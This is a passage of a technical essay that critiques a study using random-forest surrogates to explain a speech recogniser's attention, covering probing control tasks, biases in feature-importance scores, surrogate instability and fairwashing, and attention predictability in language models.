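A flexible predictor can also score well on arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes on ELMo, a language model. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb every time. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task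 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes scored about the same on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed that score but lowered the score on random tags by 12 points. Dropout, a common way to restrain networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the larger probe did slightly better with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

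Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, so a probe there can rely on memorised tags.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that memorising is part of knowing a language rather than a fault, and that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. They also object that the control task is unnatural because it always gives "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb. Their argument seems right if the aim is to measure information, but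 it is less persuasive when the probe or tree is meant to explain something, because a long list of memorised cases explains very little.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the comparison with random tags but measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to somebody who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. In one experiment, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. The random tags were learnable, but only with a much more complicated probe. One version of the method trains a probe on growing portions of the data and adds up the bits needed to encode the labels in each new portion. This version would work for forests without changing how they grow.

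Some later studies found that control tasks did not suit their case. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are irrelevant to its character-counting task, because no probe could get the answer by memorising a label for each token. Selectivity can also be hard to interpret when it is negative, as it was throughout training for two grammatical measures in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

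Control tasks are still used regularly, in varying forms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on a three-way task scored between 69% and 91% with real labels and about 33% after the labels were completely shuffled. This is a fairly weak check because completely shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to test data, so even a very flexible probe should fall to chance unless there is leakage. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffling with a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the text, which tests whether the network's vectors are needed.

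Belinkov notes that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of words and is harder to apply elsewhere. Attention cells have positions but no vocabulary, so recent work on position comes closer to a suitable control for the trees. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls. One gives every state at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between examples, and its control probes do no better than a rule based on position alone.

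The same swap would be easy with attention matrices. The forests would be trained as before, but with the earlier rows from one recording and the labels from another, at the same output step. Their accuracy would then come from position, and any increase with the correct labels would come from the earlier attention. A second control could detect leakage by giving all the cells in each recording the same random label, "high" or "low". A forest could then clearly beat 50% on test data only if its training data included parts of the same recordings.

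### What a good score does establish

Suppose a forest still scores 80% when tested only on real cells from new recordings. Pimentel and colleagues show how a predictor's performance sets a lower limit on the information in its inputs, and accuracy gives a similar limit. The labels split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. A predictor that is right 80% of the time leaves at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of an 80/20 split. The earlier levels must therefore carry at least 0.28 bits about each label, and a better predictor could only raise that limit. If 60% of the cells were padding, 80% of the labels would be "low" and their entropy would be 0.72 bits, so the same 80% accuracy would give a lower limit of zero.

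Some of the 0.28 bits might be available from position, or from the last row alone. Pimentel and colleagues define gain as the information in the full input minus the information in a simpler version of it. In their comparison of BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with plain word vectors, the gain was at most about 12% for grammatical dependencies. For attention, the simpler version could be the cell's own previous label. A positive gain would then mean that the rest of the earlier attention helps to predict where the network attends next, and so that attention levels follow a pattern over time beyond staying the same. It would not show that the network uses that information, because, as Belinkov stresses, a probe can find information that plays no part in a network's output.

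## What split conditions and influence scores show

Finding the pattern that the attention levels follow requires looking inside the trees, since even high accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Trees are attractive as surrogates mainly because anyone can put their tests into words.

### Reading one tree

In a hypothetical example, a tree predicts whether a single cell, frame 100 at output step 11, will be "high" or "low". Its features are the levels of all the frames at step 10, and its training data are 616 examples, one from each recording. The top node tests whether frame 100 was above level 5. If it was, the tree next tests frame 115, and otherwise it tests frame 90.

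| Frame 100 at step 10 | Next test | Examples at the leaf | "High" among them | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | Frame 115 above 8 | 90 | 20 | Low |
| Above 5 | Frame 115 at 8 or below | 220 | 190 | High |
| 5 or below | Frame 90 above 8 | 80 | 56 | High |
| 5 or below | Frame 90 at 8 or below | 226 | 26 | Low |

A path through the tree becomes an if-then rule when its tests are joined with "and". For instance, the path in the third row becomes "if frame 100 was at level 5 or below and frame 90 was above level 8, then frame 100 will be 'high' at the next step". The four rules fit the plausible explanation that attention moves from left to right. A peak at frame 90 would then be about to reach frame 100, while a peak at frame 115 would already have passed it.

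The counts at the leaves indicate how far to trust each rule. The rule in the last row holds for 200 of 226 examples (88%), but the one about frame 90 holds for only 56 of 80 (70%). With 80 examples, chance could move that share by ten percentage points. The share will probably also be lower in new recordings, because the program picked the test for how well it separated these examples.

### Reading a hundred trees

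Each forest in the speech study has 100 trees. Bride and colleagues define the rule behind a forest's prediction as every condition on the paths an example follows, joined with "and". If each tree has nine leaves, a path contains about three conditions, so the rule for one cell has around 300. With 6,000 leaves per tree, it has over 1,200. Nobody can check such a rule by eye, and the trees whose paths it combines may disagree on the prediction.

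Silas includes a tool that condenses these rules by collecting the paths that predict a given class and looking for the largest set of conditions that a single example could satisfy. Bride and colleagues found that these conditions described only a very small set of clear-cut cases, so the tool works on samples of conditions, paths or trees instead. From a forest trained on a diabetes data set of 768 people, it produced a short list of value ranges for each diagnosis. The list is readable, but it summarizes the forest and is not the rule the forest uses to predict.

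Wang and colleagues do not report a list of this kind, only their condition counts and average influence scores.

### A frequent condition is not a large effect

Wang and colleagues conclude from the prevalence of high levels in the conditions that higher attention weights have a larger impact on later attention, but this doesn't follow. In the invented tree, level 8 occurs in two conditions and level 5 in only one. Yet the one test at level 5 sorts all 616 examples, the same 616 that the two tests at level 8 sort between them. A frame at level 2 also goes through the test "above 8", and failing the test matters as much for the prediction as passing it.

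A high threshold suggests that the difference between levels 8 and 9 is more useful for prediction than the difference between levels 2 and 3. That would not be surprising, because the weights in the tail of an attention row differ little.

Counting tests also favours those near the leaves, because a tree has more of them. A test just above two leaves of 64 examples sorts 128 examples, so about five such tests sort as many as the one test at the top. Some tests near the leaves don't change any predictions. If 50 of the 64 examples in one leaf are "high" and 60 of the 64 in the other are, both leaves predict "high", and the test that separates them only changes the tree's confidence.

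A more direct way to measure a condition's effect is to delete it and see which predictions change. Deleting the test on frame 115 from the invented tree would change 90 predictions from "low" to "high" and leave 50 fewer correct.

Chance also affects the counts. Silas considers only a random selection of features at each node, so any given frame, however informative, can probably be the top split in only about four trees out of 100.

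### How Silas weights conditions and features

Influence scores are supposed to improve on raw counts. Bride and colleagues describe weights for three parts of a forest. The weight of a node's condition is its information gain. The weight of a path is 1 minus the entropy of its leaf, so a pure leaf counts fully and an evenly mixed one counts for nothing. The weight of a tree is its score on the training examples that its random resample left out. (That score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the tree ranks a random "high" example above a random "low" one.)

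In the invented tree, the path to the leaf with 200 "low" examples out of 226 has a weight of 0.49, and the less reliable path through frame 90 has a weight of 0.12. The gains of the tests are 0.12 bits for frame 100 at the top, 0.28 for frame 115 and 0.23 for frame 90, so the top test matters least by this measure. But only about half the examples reach each of the lower tests. Multiplying each gain by the share of examples that reach the test gives nearly equal values of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.11, so the ranking depends on whether the formula accounts for that share.

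Silas reports the importance of whole features as percentages. For example, Bride and colleagues say that age contributes 26.55% of the decision-making in their diabetes forest. They give no formula for these percentages, although they say that two existing explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, inspired the calculation. Their 2019 paper also does not define an "influence score". Wang and colleagues, who cite a 2021 journal article on Silas, report influence scores without defining them, so readers of the speech study cannot tell whether the scores come from information gain, changes in accuracy or something else.

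The percentages also always add up to 100, even for a forest trained on coin flips, so a feature's share means little without the forest's accuracy on real cells.

### Features with many values

If the influence scores come from information gain, they probably have a bias that Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated by simulation in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 120 cases, with one continuous feature and four categorical ones that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The outcome was a coin flip, so none of the five features could help predict it. A standard random forest nevertheless split more often on the features with many categories. Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits reduce the mixture of classes, was even more strongly biased towards those features and the continuous one.

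A feature with more values can be split in more ways. Two categories allow one split and four allow seven, and the program keeps the best one. The more splits it tries, the more likely it is that one looks good by chance. Forests usually draw each tree's examples with replacement, which makes this worse by exaggerating accidental patterns in the data.

In a second simulation, the two-category feature did affect the outcome, but Gini importance failed to pick it out even when the effect was strong. Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which is the drop in accuracy after shuffling one feature's values among the examples. It was correct on average but varied widely for features with many categories. As a result, in 1,000 runs with a weak effect, it ranked the useful feature highest only 19% of the time, about as often as a random pick from the five features would. With the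 strongest effect, it did so 93% of the time. A different type of forest, which adjusts for the number of categories and samples without replacement, reached 37% with the weak effect and 99% with the strongest.

This bias may matter for attention levels even though every feature has the same possible values. Strobl and colleagues warn that features of the same type can still differ in how many values occur in a given sample. Frame 100 probably takes every level somewhere in the 770 recordings, while frame 650 is padding in nearly all of them.

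Importance scores may still favour some features over others when all features have the same number of values. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) reports that importance based on splits also favours genetic markers whose rarer variant is fairly common (a high minor allele frequency). By analogy, it would favour frames whose levels vary a lot over frames that almost always stay at one level.

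This makes comparisons between frames doubtful, but probably explains less of the decline in influence over time, because the same frame varies about as much in one row as in the next. The start of a recording could be an exception. Row 5 has only four rows before it, and Wang and colleagues do not say what fills the other four places when the features cover eight earlier rows. If the filler is a constant, no tree can split on it, and including those places would lower the average influence of older rows.

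### Features that can replace each other

Attention levels are also strongly correlated, both between neighbouring frames and between successive rows. This affects importance scores, as an extreme case shows. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other, each "high" in half the examples and "low" in the other half, and the label always matches them. A forest of 100 trees is then always right, whichever copy each tree tests. By chance, 60 trees might test copy A and the other 40 copy B.

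| Measure of importance | Copy A | Copy B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, averaged over trees | 30 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, majority vote | 50 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing and refitting | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |

The copies contain the same information, but copy B looks fairly important by one measure and completely unimportant by another. In another forest, the 60 and the 40 could be swapped. The measures agree only when one treats the pair as a unit. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, also consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle correlated features together and then refit the model.

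A useless feature can also gain importance from a useful one that it resembles. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, trace a bias towards correlated features partly to the way trees choose their splits and partly to the shuffling. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* confirms that correlated features receive higher importance scores when they are associated with the outcome, but points out that this is not always a fault. In a search for disease genes, for example, a marker near the relevant variant can help locate it. But when the aim is to find which earlier attention levels affect later ones, a high score for a frame that only resembles the relevant one is misleading.

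This also affects how to interpret the decline in influence from recent rows to older ones. If a cell keeps its label from one step to the next 90% of the time, and nothing else affects it, its label matches the one k steps earlier with probability (1 + 0.8^k)/2.

| Steps back | Agreement with the current label | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 4 | 70% | 0.12 bits |
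| 8 | 58% | 0.02 bits |

Only the last step matters by construction, but older labels still help predict the current one. Silas's random selection will often include an older label without the latest one, and the tree may then split on the older label. The influence scores would then decline smoothly with distance, much like those Wang and colleagues report. A memory of a single step could therefore produce such a curve, so the curve cannot show how much weight the network itself gives to each earlier row.

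### Shuffling creates impossible examples

If the influence scores instead come from shuffling, correlation causes another problem. Shuffling one feature breaks its link with the others, so the forest has to predict for combinations absent from its training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. In an attention matrix, shuffling could put a real level in the middle of the padding, or a padding zero in the middle of the speech.

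A simulation tested the consequences on data with ten features and a known formula. Five features had an effect of 1, and the rest had effects of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When two of the features with an effect of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling in random forests and small neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above the feature with an effect of 1.2. The order stayed correct in linear models, since they extend the same straight line to the impossible combinations that shuffling creates.

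A simpler simulation shows why trees overrate useless features. The outcome depended on only one feature, and a second, useless feature was closely correlated with it. The training points therefore lay along a diagonal, but shuffling spread the test points over the whole square. In the corners without training points, some trees predict from training points at one end of the diagonal and some from points at the other end. Predictions change a lot when shuffling moves a point into one of these corners, so the useless feature looks important.

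The choice of measure also changes feature rankings on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but quite low when they trained a new forest after each shuffle. Retraining avoids the impossible combinations but requires one more model per feature. Another option is to draw new values for a feature that are plausible given the others, which requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also consider ordinary shuffling flawed because of these extrapolation errors, and they propose three alternatives in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

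For the speech study, shuffling a whole earlier row and retraining would take only eight extra forests per predicted cell. This would show how much each row adds to the others, which is more useful than an undefined score.

### Different trees with the same fidelity

Going back to a single tree avoids the need for importance scores but lowers accuracy. A slightly different sample can also produce a quite different tree. When two tests have nearly the same gain, a handful of examples can determine which one the tree uses, and a change at the top alters everything below it. Attention data probably contain many such near-ties, because neighboring frames, such as 100 and 101, usually have similar levels.

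Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much a surrogate tree's structure varies between fits. They trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated points, then fitted a five-layer tree to it 100 times, each time on newly generated points labelled by the forest. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average. Raising the limit on generated points from 10,000 per node to a million hardly changed this agreement, but it did change the trees' structure. All 100 trees were identical only at the million-point limit, even though the simulated data already had an almost tree-like pattern. At lower limits, trees that matched the forest about equally well would have given a reader different explanations.

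Their method makes trees more stable by generating points until the winning test is unlikely to lose to another test in a fresh sample. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so one can estimate how many are necessary:

new number = current number × (z for the target risk / z for the current risk)²

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the stated probability. If 10,000 points leave a 30% risk that the runner-up would win next time, lowering the risk to 10% takes about 10,000 × (1.28/0.52)², or 60,000 points.

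Real data can require more generated points. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 836 people's answers to an 88-question survey on depression. With up to 500,000 generated points per split, the most common tree structure appeared in 86 of 100 attempts. Using this method to stabilise a tree for one attention cell would require running the recogniser on far more speech than TIMIT contains.

### Surrogates chosen for their appearance

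Which of several faithful surrogates a reader sees can depend on chance, but someone can also choose it deliberately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) prove that this is possible even with perfect fidelity, using two features that always have the same value. The model uses the one people would object to, and the surrogate uses the other. Their predictions always match, so no fidelity score can reveal the substitution.

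In a user study about bail decisions, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted. They trained it on records of about 32,000 defendants, and it was 83% accurate. This "black box" was itself a readable set of rules, so they could also test what people thought of the actual model.

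Next, the researchers fitted three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
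| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each (9.1% is one person in eleven), so the percentages are imprecise. The gap is still hard to attribute to chance, and it appeared even though the instructions said the explanations were only correlational. The six remaining students could explore several explanations of the model interactively, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interaction solves the problem.

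This kind of deception is called fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents LaundryML, an algorithm that lists many rule-based surrogates, taking both fidelity and fairness into account, so that a dishonest company could pick one that makes its model look fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such surrogates can generalize beyond the people who demanded an explanation, and even to other models. They expect fairwashing to be hard to detect in practice, and propose measuring its risk by how much unfairness varies among high-fidelity surrogates.

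The choice of features, such as the restriction to earlier attention levels, can mislead people about the attention of a small speech recogniser without anyone intending it. The same concern applies to newer interpretability methods, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists a "proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

### Do stable splits deserve more trust?

A defender of tree surrogates could reply that a split that recurs across refits is unlikely to be an accident. Zhou and colleagues similarly regard an explanation as spurious if it could change by chance while the prediction stays the same. Reproducibility seems a reasonable minimum requirement, but the speech study doesn't report whether its forests meet it.

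The conclusions that stability supports depend on what varies between refits. Zhou and colleagues generated new points each time but kept the same trained forest, and did not examine whether a forest trained on a different original sample would have led to a different tree. Refitting trees many times to the attention of one recogniser would leave an equivalent gap. To learn whether a split reflects how such recognisers generally attend, one would also have to train several of them from different random starting points.

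A misleading split can also be stable across refits. The preference for features with many categories appeared in averages over 1,000 data sets of pure noise, so more refits would only have confirmed it. Similarly, if someone leaves race out of the available features, no refit will produce a surrogate that includes it.

Conversely, an unstable split can hide a stable finding. If the top split sometimes uses frame 100 and sometimes frame 101, neither frame may appear very often, although every tree first splits on attention in nearly the same place. Grouping the features before counting would make more sense, for instance into the cell itself, the frames just before it and the frames just after it. One could then remove a whole group and refit the trees. If accuracy holds up without a group that had appeared in every refit, its splits were stable, but other features can support an equally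 accurate explanation.

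## Comparing the trees' account with the network's equations

Removing features and refitting the trees only compares one set of trees with another. The trees in the speech study can also be checked against the network itself, because Chorowski and colleagues published the equations for the kind of attention it used. Wang and colleagues cite that work but don't give their own equations or filter sizes, so the details may differ, but the inputs should be the same. The comparison below also assumes that each matrix row is one output step, as the sizes of the matrices suggest.

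### How hybrid attention computes a row

Before output step i, the network passes the previous attention row through a set of filters. Chorowski and colleagues used ten, each 201 frames wide:

f(i, j) = sum of F(m) × weight(i − 1, j − m), for m from −100 to 100

For every frame j, this gives ten numbers that summarise how much attention the surrounding frames have just received, up to about a second of speech in each direction. The network learns the filters during training. If one of them had a single large value at m = 10, for example, frame 100 would get a large number whenever frame 90 had been the focus one step earlier. The score of frame j is then

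score(i, j) = w · tanh(W s(i − 1) + V h(j) + U f(i, j) + b)

| Term | What it contributes | Same for every frame? |
|---|---|---|
| W s(i − 1) | The decoder's state before this step | Yes |
| V h(j) | The encoded sound of frame j and its surroundings | No |
| U f(i, j) | The previous attention around frame j | No |
| b | A learned constant | Yes |

W, V and U are learned matrices that each turn an input into 512 values, and the network adds these sets of values element by element. The tanh function maps each sum into the range from −1 to 1, and w combines the 512 results into one score. Softmax then converts the scores of all the frames into the new row. Content-based attention uses the same formula without the term U f(i, j).

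The decoder's state adds the same amount to every frame, and softmax's output doesn't change when all the scores rise equally. Without tanh, the state would therefore have no effect on attention. With tanh, it can change how much the other inputs matter. For example, suppose that the sound contributes 1 to one of the 512 values for one frame and −1 for another. If the state contributes 0, tanh gives 0.76 and −0.76. If the state contributes 3, tanh gives 0.999 and 0.964, so this value barely distinguishes the two frames.

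After each output, the network updates the decoder's state using the old state, the weighted mixture of frames and the output. Rows before the last one can therefore affect the new row only through the decoder's state or the rows in between.

The trees' features are quite different from these inputs:

| Information | Network's score for a frame | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Last row | Exact weights within 100 frames | Levels of all frames |
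| Older rows | Only indirectly | Levels in up to seven more rows |
| Decoder's state | Yes | No |
| Encoded sound | Yes | No |

### A dependence that is partly built in

In a hybrid network, some of the dependence that Wang and colleagues report comes from the design, because the formula takes the previous row as an input.

Training, not the design, determines how strong the dependence is, and it could have left the values in U so small that the previous row hardly mattered. Chorowski and colleagues deliberately let the network learn how to combine location with content, so it is reasonable to investigate the size of the effect. The trees' accuracy does not measure that size, because it also reflects everything else that makes successive rows alike.

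Examining the network's own parameters is more direct. In the earlier speech model from *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN*, the previous row enters through a single number, its average position. The network multiplies the exponential of each frame's score by a learned function of the frame's distance from that position. The plotted function favours frames about four ahead of the previous position and strongly suppresses all frames behind it, and most of what it lets through is between 0 and 12 frames ahead. This curve describes one way the network's attention depends on its past, and obtaining it required no surrogate. The ten filters of a hybrid network are harder to interpret because they pass through U and tanh, but one can plot them too.

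### Inputs the trees never received

The trees' inputs didn't include the encoder and decoder states, so the experiment can't support Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that earlier attention matters more than those states.

A hypothetical recogniser shows how wrong the conclusion could be. Suppose its attention is purely content-based, so the decoder's state and the encoded sound alone determine whether each cell is "high" or "low", and a cell's label changes at 20% of steps. Copying the previous label would then be right 80% of the time, even though the formula never uses the previous row.

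Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) found something similar in real networks. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, they trained networks to replace each word in a sequence with its counterpart from a three-word dictionary. In their simplest recurrent network with attention, the score is the product of a decoder state and an encoder state, and the previous row is not an input. They split each state into the average for its position in the sequence, an average for the word at that position, and a remainder. The position averages alone were enough to describe the attention, which ran along the diagonal whatever the words were.

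A forest fitted to those matrices could predict nearly every level from earlier rows. The speech study's reasoning would then imply that the encoder and decoder states hardly matter, even though they produce all of the attention.

Aitken and colleagues also found that the word-dependent parts of the states matter more in tasks where the attention matrix varies from one input to the next. It varies in speech because people speak at different rates and say different things, so omitting the encoded sound is especially unfortunate.

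A fairer comparison would train one forest on earlier rows, another on the decoder's state and the encoded sound, and a third on all of these. If the third did no better than the first, the decoder's state and the encoded sound would add nothing to the prediction beyond what the earlier rows provide. The comparison would still not show how much of the network's attention is due to each input. Because of tanh, the effect of the previous row depends on the decoder's state, so there may be no single answer to which matters more.

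### Why four rows can help when only one enters the formula

The forests became more accurate with up to four earlier rows, although the network directly uses only the last one. A longer memory in the attention mechanism could explain this, but so could the way Silas samples features, and there are at least two other possible explanations.

One explanation is that the older rows partly make up for the missing decoder state. Each row determines which sounds the decoder receives, so the older rows helped produce that state and carry information about it. If two recordings have the same last row but different earlier rows, the decoder has probably received different sounds and is in a different state.

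The other explanation is that levels lose information, and older rows can restore some of it. Imagine recordings with seven frames, in which the focus moves one frame per output if the speaker is slow and two if the speaker is fast. Only the focus counts as "high", written as 1:

| | Slow speaker | Fast speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps back | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| One step back | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
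| Row to predict | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |

The row one step back is the same for the slow and fast speakers. If the two are equally common, a tree with only this row can do no better than chance at predicting whether the focus will move to frame 5 or frame 6. A second row shows the speed, which determines the next frame, so a third row would add nothing.

The network might need only one row, because it uses exact weights. Suppose one step back, frames 4 and 5 have weights of 0.7 and 0.2 for the slow speaker, and 0.6 and 0.3 for the fast one. The difference reveals the speed, but it disappears when both rows become 0 0 0 1 0 0 0.

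Wang and colleagues' features have ten levels instead of two, but this may not help much within the focus of attention, where it matters most. Level 10 contains the top tenth of all weights, or about 30 cells in an average row of 304. The whole focus will often fit into those cells, so a tree's input would be a flat block of tens where the network's weights form a peak with a particular shape.

Mathematicians have studied this effect in Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Merging states into groups is called lumping, and the sequence of groups generally loses the Markov property (Geiger and Temmel, 2012, *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*). Kemeny and Snell called a chain "lumpable" if its sequence of groups keeps the property. Gurvits and Ledoux proved that lumpable chains are nowhere dense, so an arbitrarily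 small change to the transition probabilities can destroy lumpability.

One of Geiger and Temmel's examples merges four states of a Markov chain into two groups. Their transition probabilities imply that the chance of leaving the first group is 10% if the chain has just entered it and 20% if it was already there one step earlier. The last two groups therefore predict the next one better than the last group alone does, and older groups add nothing. An observer who saw only the groups might conclude that the process has a two-step memory, although the underlying chain has a one-step memory.

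These results apply to finite chains in a steady state, whereas an utterance has a beginning and an end. Still, the speech study's trees are in a similar position, because they see a coarse version of only part of what the network uses. Additional rows would probably help the trees, even if the network had no direct link to those rows.

Giving the trees exact weights instead of levels, and then adding the decoder's state, would help to separate the explanations. If the older rows stopped helping after the first change, they had helped because the weights were given as levels. If they stopped helping only after the second, they had been providing information about the decoder's state.

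### Prediction and causation

The economist Clive Granger defined causation in terms of prediction, and his definition is widely used. In his sense, one series causes a second series if the past of the first improves forecasts of the second beyond what all other available information provides. The speech study doesn't meet this standard, because the other information would have to include the decoder's state and the encoded sound.

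If a forecaster had both of these and the exact previous row, older rows could not improve the forecast, since the formula would already determine the new row. The older rows would fail Granger's test even though they helped form the decoder's state and so were causes in the ordinary sense. Granger's definition can therefore miss indirect causes. It can also suggest causes that don't exist when the forecaster lacks relevant information, which is the more serious danger for the speech study.

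In speech, the recording is one obvious common cause. Any recogniser that works well has to follow the order of the sounds in the recording, so successive rows will be related whether or not one influences the next.

One could test this with two recognisers trained separately on the same corpus. Both would have to produce the correct transcript for each recording, so that their rows correspond. A forest would predict each row of the second network from the earlier rows of the first. Neither network affects the other, so the forest's accuracy could come only from the recording, the transcript and whatever both networks learned. If the forest did almost as well as one trained on the second network's own earlier rows, the common cause would explain most of the 80%.

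Language models provide some evidence that rows can be predictable without a direct link between them. Each attention head in a transformer compares a query vector for the current step with a key vector for each earlier token. The previous row is not an input, although it can affect later steps indirectly through the text that the model generates. In *AttentionPredictor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional network to predict the next row from the last 64, so that it could choose which tokens to keep in fast memory. When the memory had room for 1,024 tokens, the tokens it chose received 89.3% of the attention of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three kinds of task. Those chosen by H2O, a simple rule that adds up past attention, received 86.9%.

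Yang and colleagues attribute this predictability to the similarity of successive queries. In simplified form, their derivation is

new score = old score + (change in query · key) / √D

where D is the length of the vectors. If the query hardly changes, neither do the scores. They measured an average cosine similarity of 86% to 87% between successive queries in two models and describe the change as relatively small. This seems a little generous. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.87 means that the difference between them is about half as long as either vector. The scores of the important tokens may still be stable if most of that change is in directions that don't affect them.

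Predictability also varies within a model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Attention changed smoothly where successive queries were similar and erratically where they differed a lot, as in "retrieval heads", which search the whole text for relevant information. *Guess-Verify-Refine* (2026) compared the sets of most important tokens that DeepSeek-V3.2 selected at consecutive steps. The overlap averaged 35% to 50% in layers 20 to 60, but only about 1% to 2% in layers 0 and 1. These figures come from a single text of about 2,000 generated tokens.

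A forest given only earlier rows could score well on some heads and badly on others, even though no head takes the previous row as an input. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a head uses the previous row.

### The claim about long-term dependence

Wang and colleagues interpret the decline in influence scores as a weakness of the attention mechanism and recommend strengthening attention over longer intervals. But a one-step memory would also produce this decline, so the decline alone is not evidence of a weakness.

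"Long" is also ambiguous. A long interval could mean many output steps between two attention rows, or a large distance between two places in the recording. The influence scores concern only the number of steps. A network could attend to a very distant frame whenever it was useful, even if rows from ten steps ago did not help predict when it would do so.

In AttentionPredictor, Yang and colleagues varied the number of earlier attention rows given to the predictor from 16 to 128 and measured a language model's average score on six tasks with long texts. The score stayed between 43.6 and 44.2, compared with 44.4 when the model kept every token. Older rows therefore contributed little, even though the model was using information from thousands of tokens away. However, the predictor had been trained only on histories of 64 rows, which may have hidden some benefit of longer ones.

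For most speech, a recogniser may not need the older rows directly, because its most recent position roughly indicates which sounds it has already transcribed. This is less true of translation, where word order can change and a network may need to keep track of which words it has already translated.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Recurrent Attention Modeling*, tested this kind of memory. They gave each input word a small LSTM that recorded the attention it had received at every earlier step, and made this record an input to the score. In a second version, the record also covered the five neighbouring words on each side. The table gives translation quality in BLEU:

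| Attention history available to the score | English–German, 2014 test | English–German, 2015 test | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None directly | 19.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| The word itself | 18.9 | 21.4 | 27.9 |
| The word and its neighbours | 19.5 | 22.0 | 28.8 |

History clearly helped in the wider version. But both versions had equally long histories, so the difference between them comes from information about neighbouring words. The experiment supports giving attention some memory of its past, but because no version used only the last row, it does not show whether the older part of that memory was useful.

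The speech results are more relevant. On ordinary TIMIT recordings, adding the previous row made little difference. Chorowski and colleagues found that it lowered the phoneme error rate on the core test set by 0.7 percentage points, but this is only about 43 phonemes and could partly be chance. On the development set, the error rate rose from 15.9% to 16.1%.

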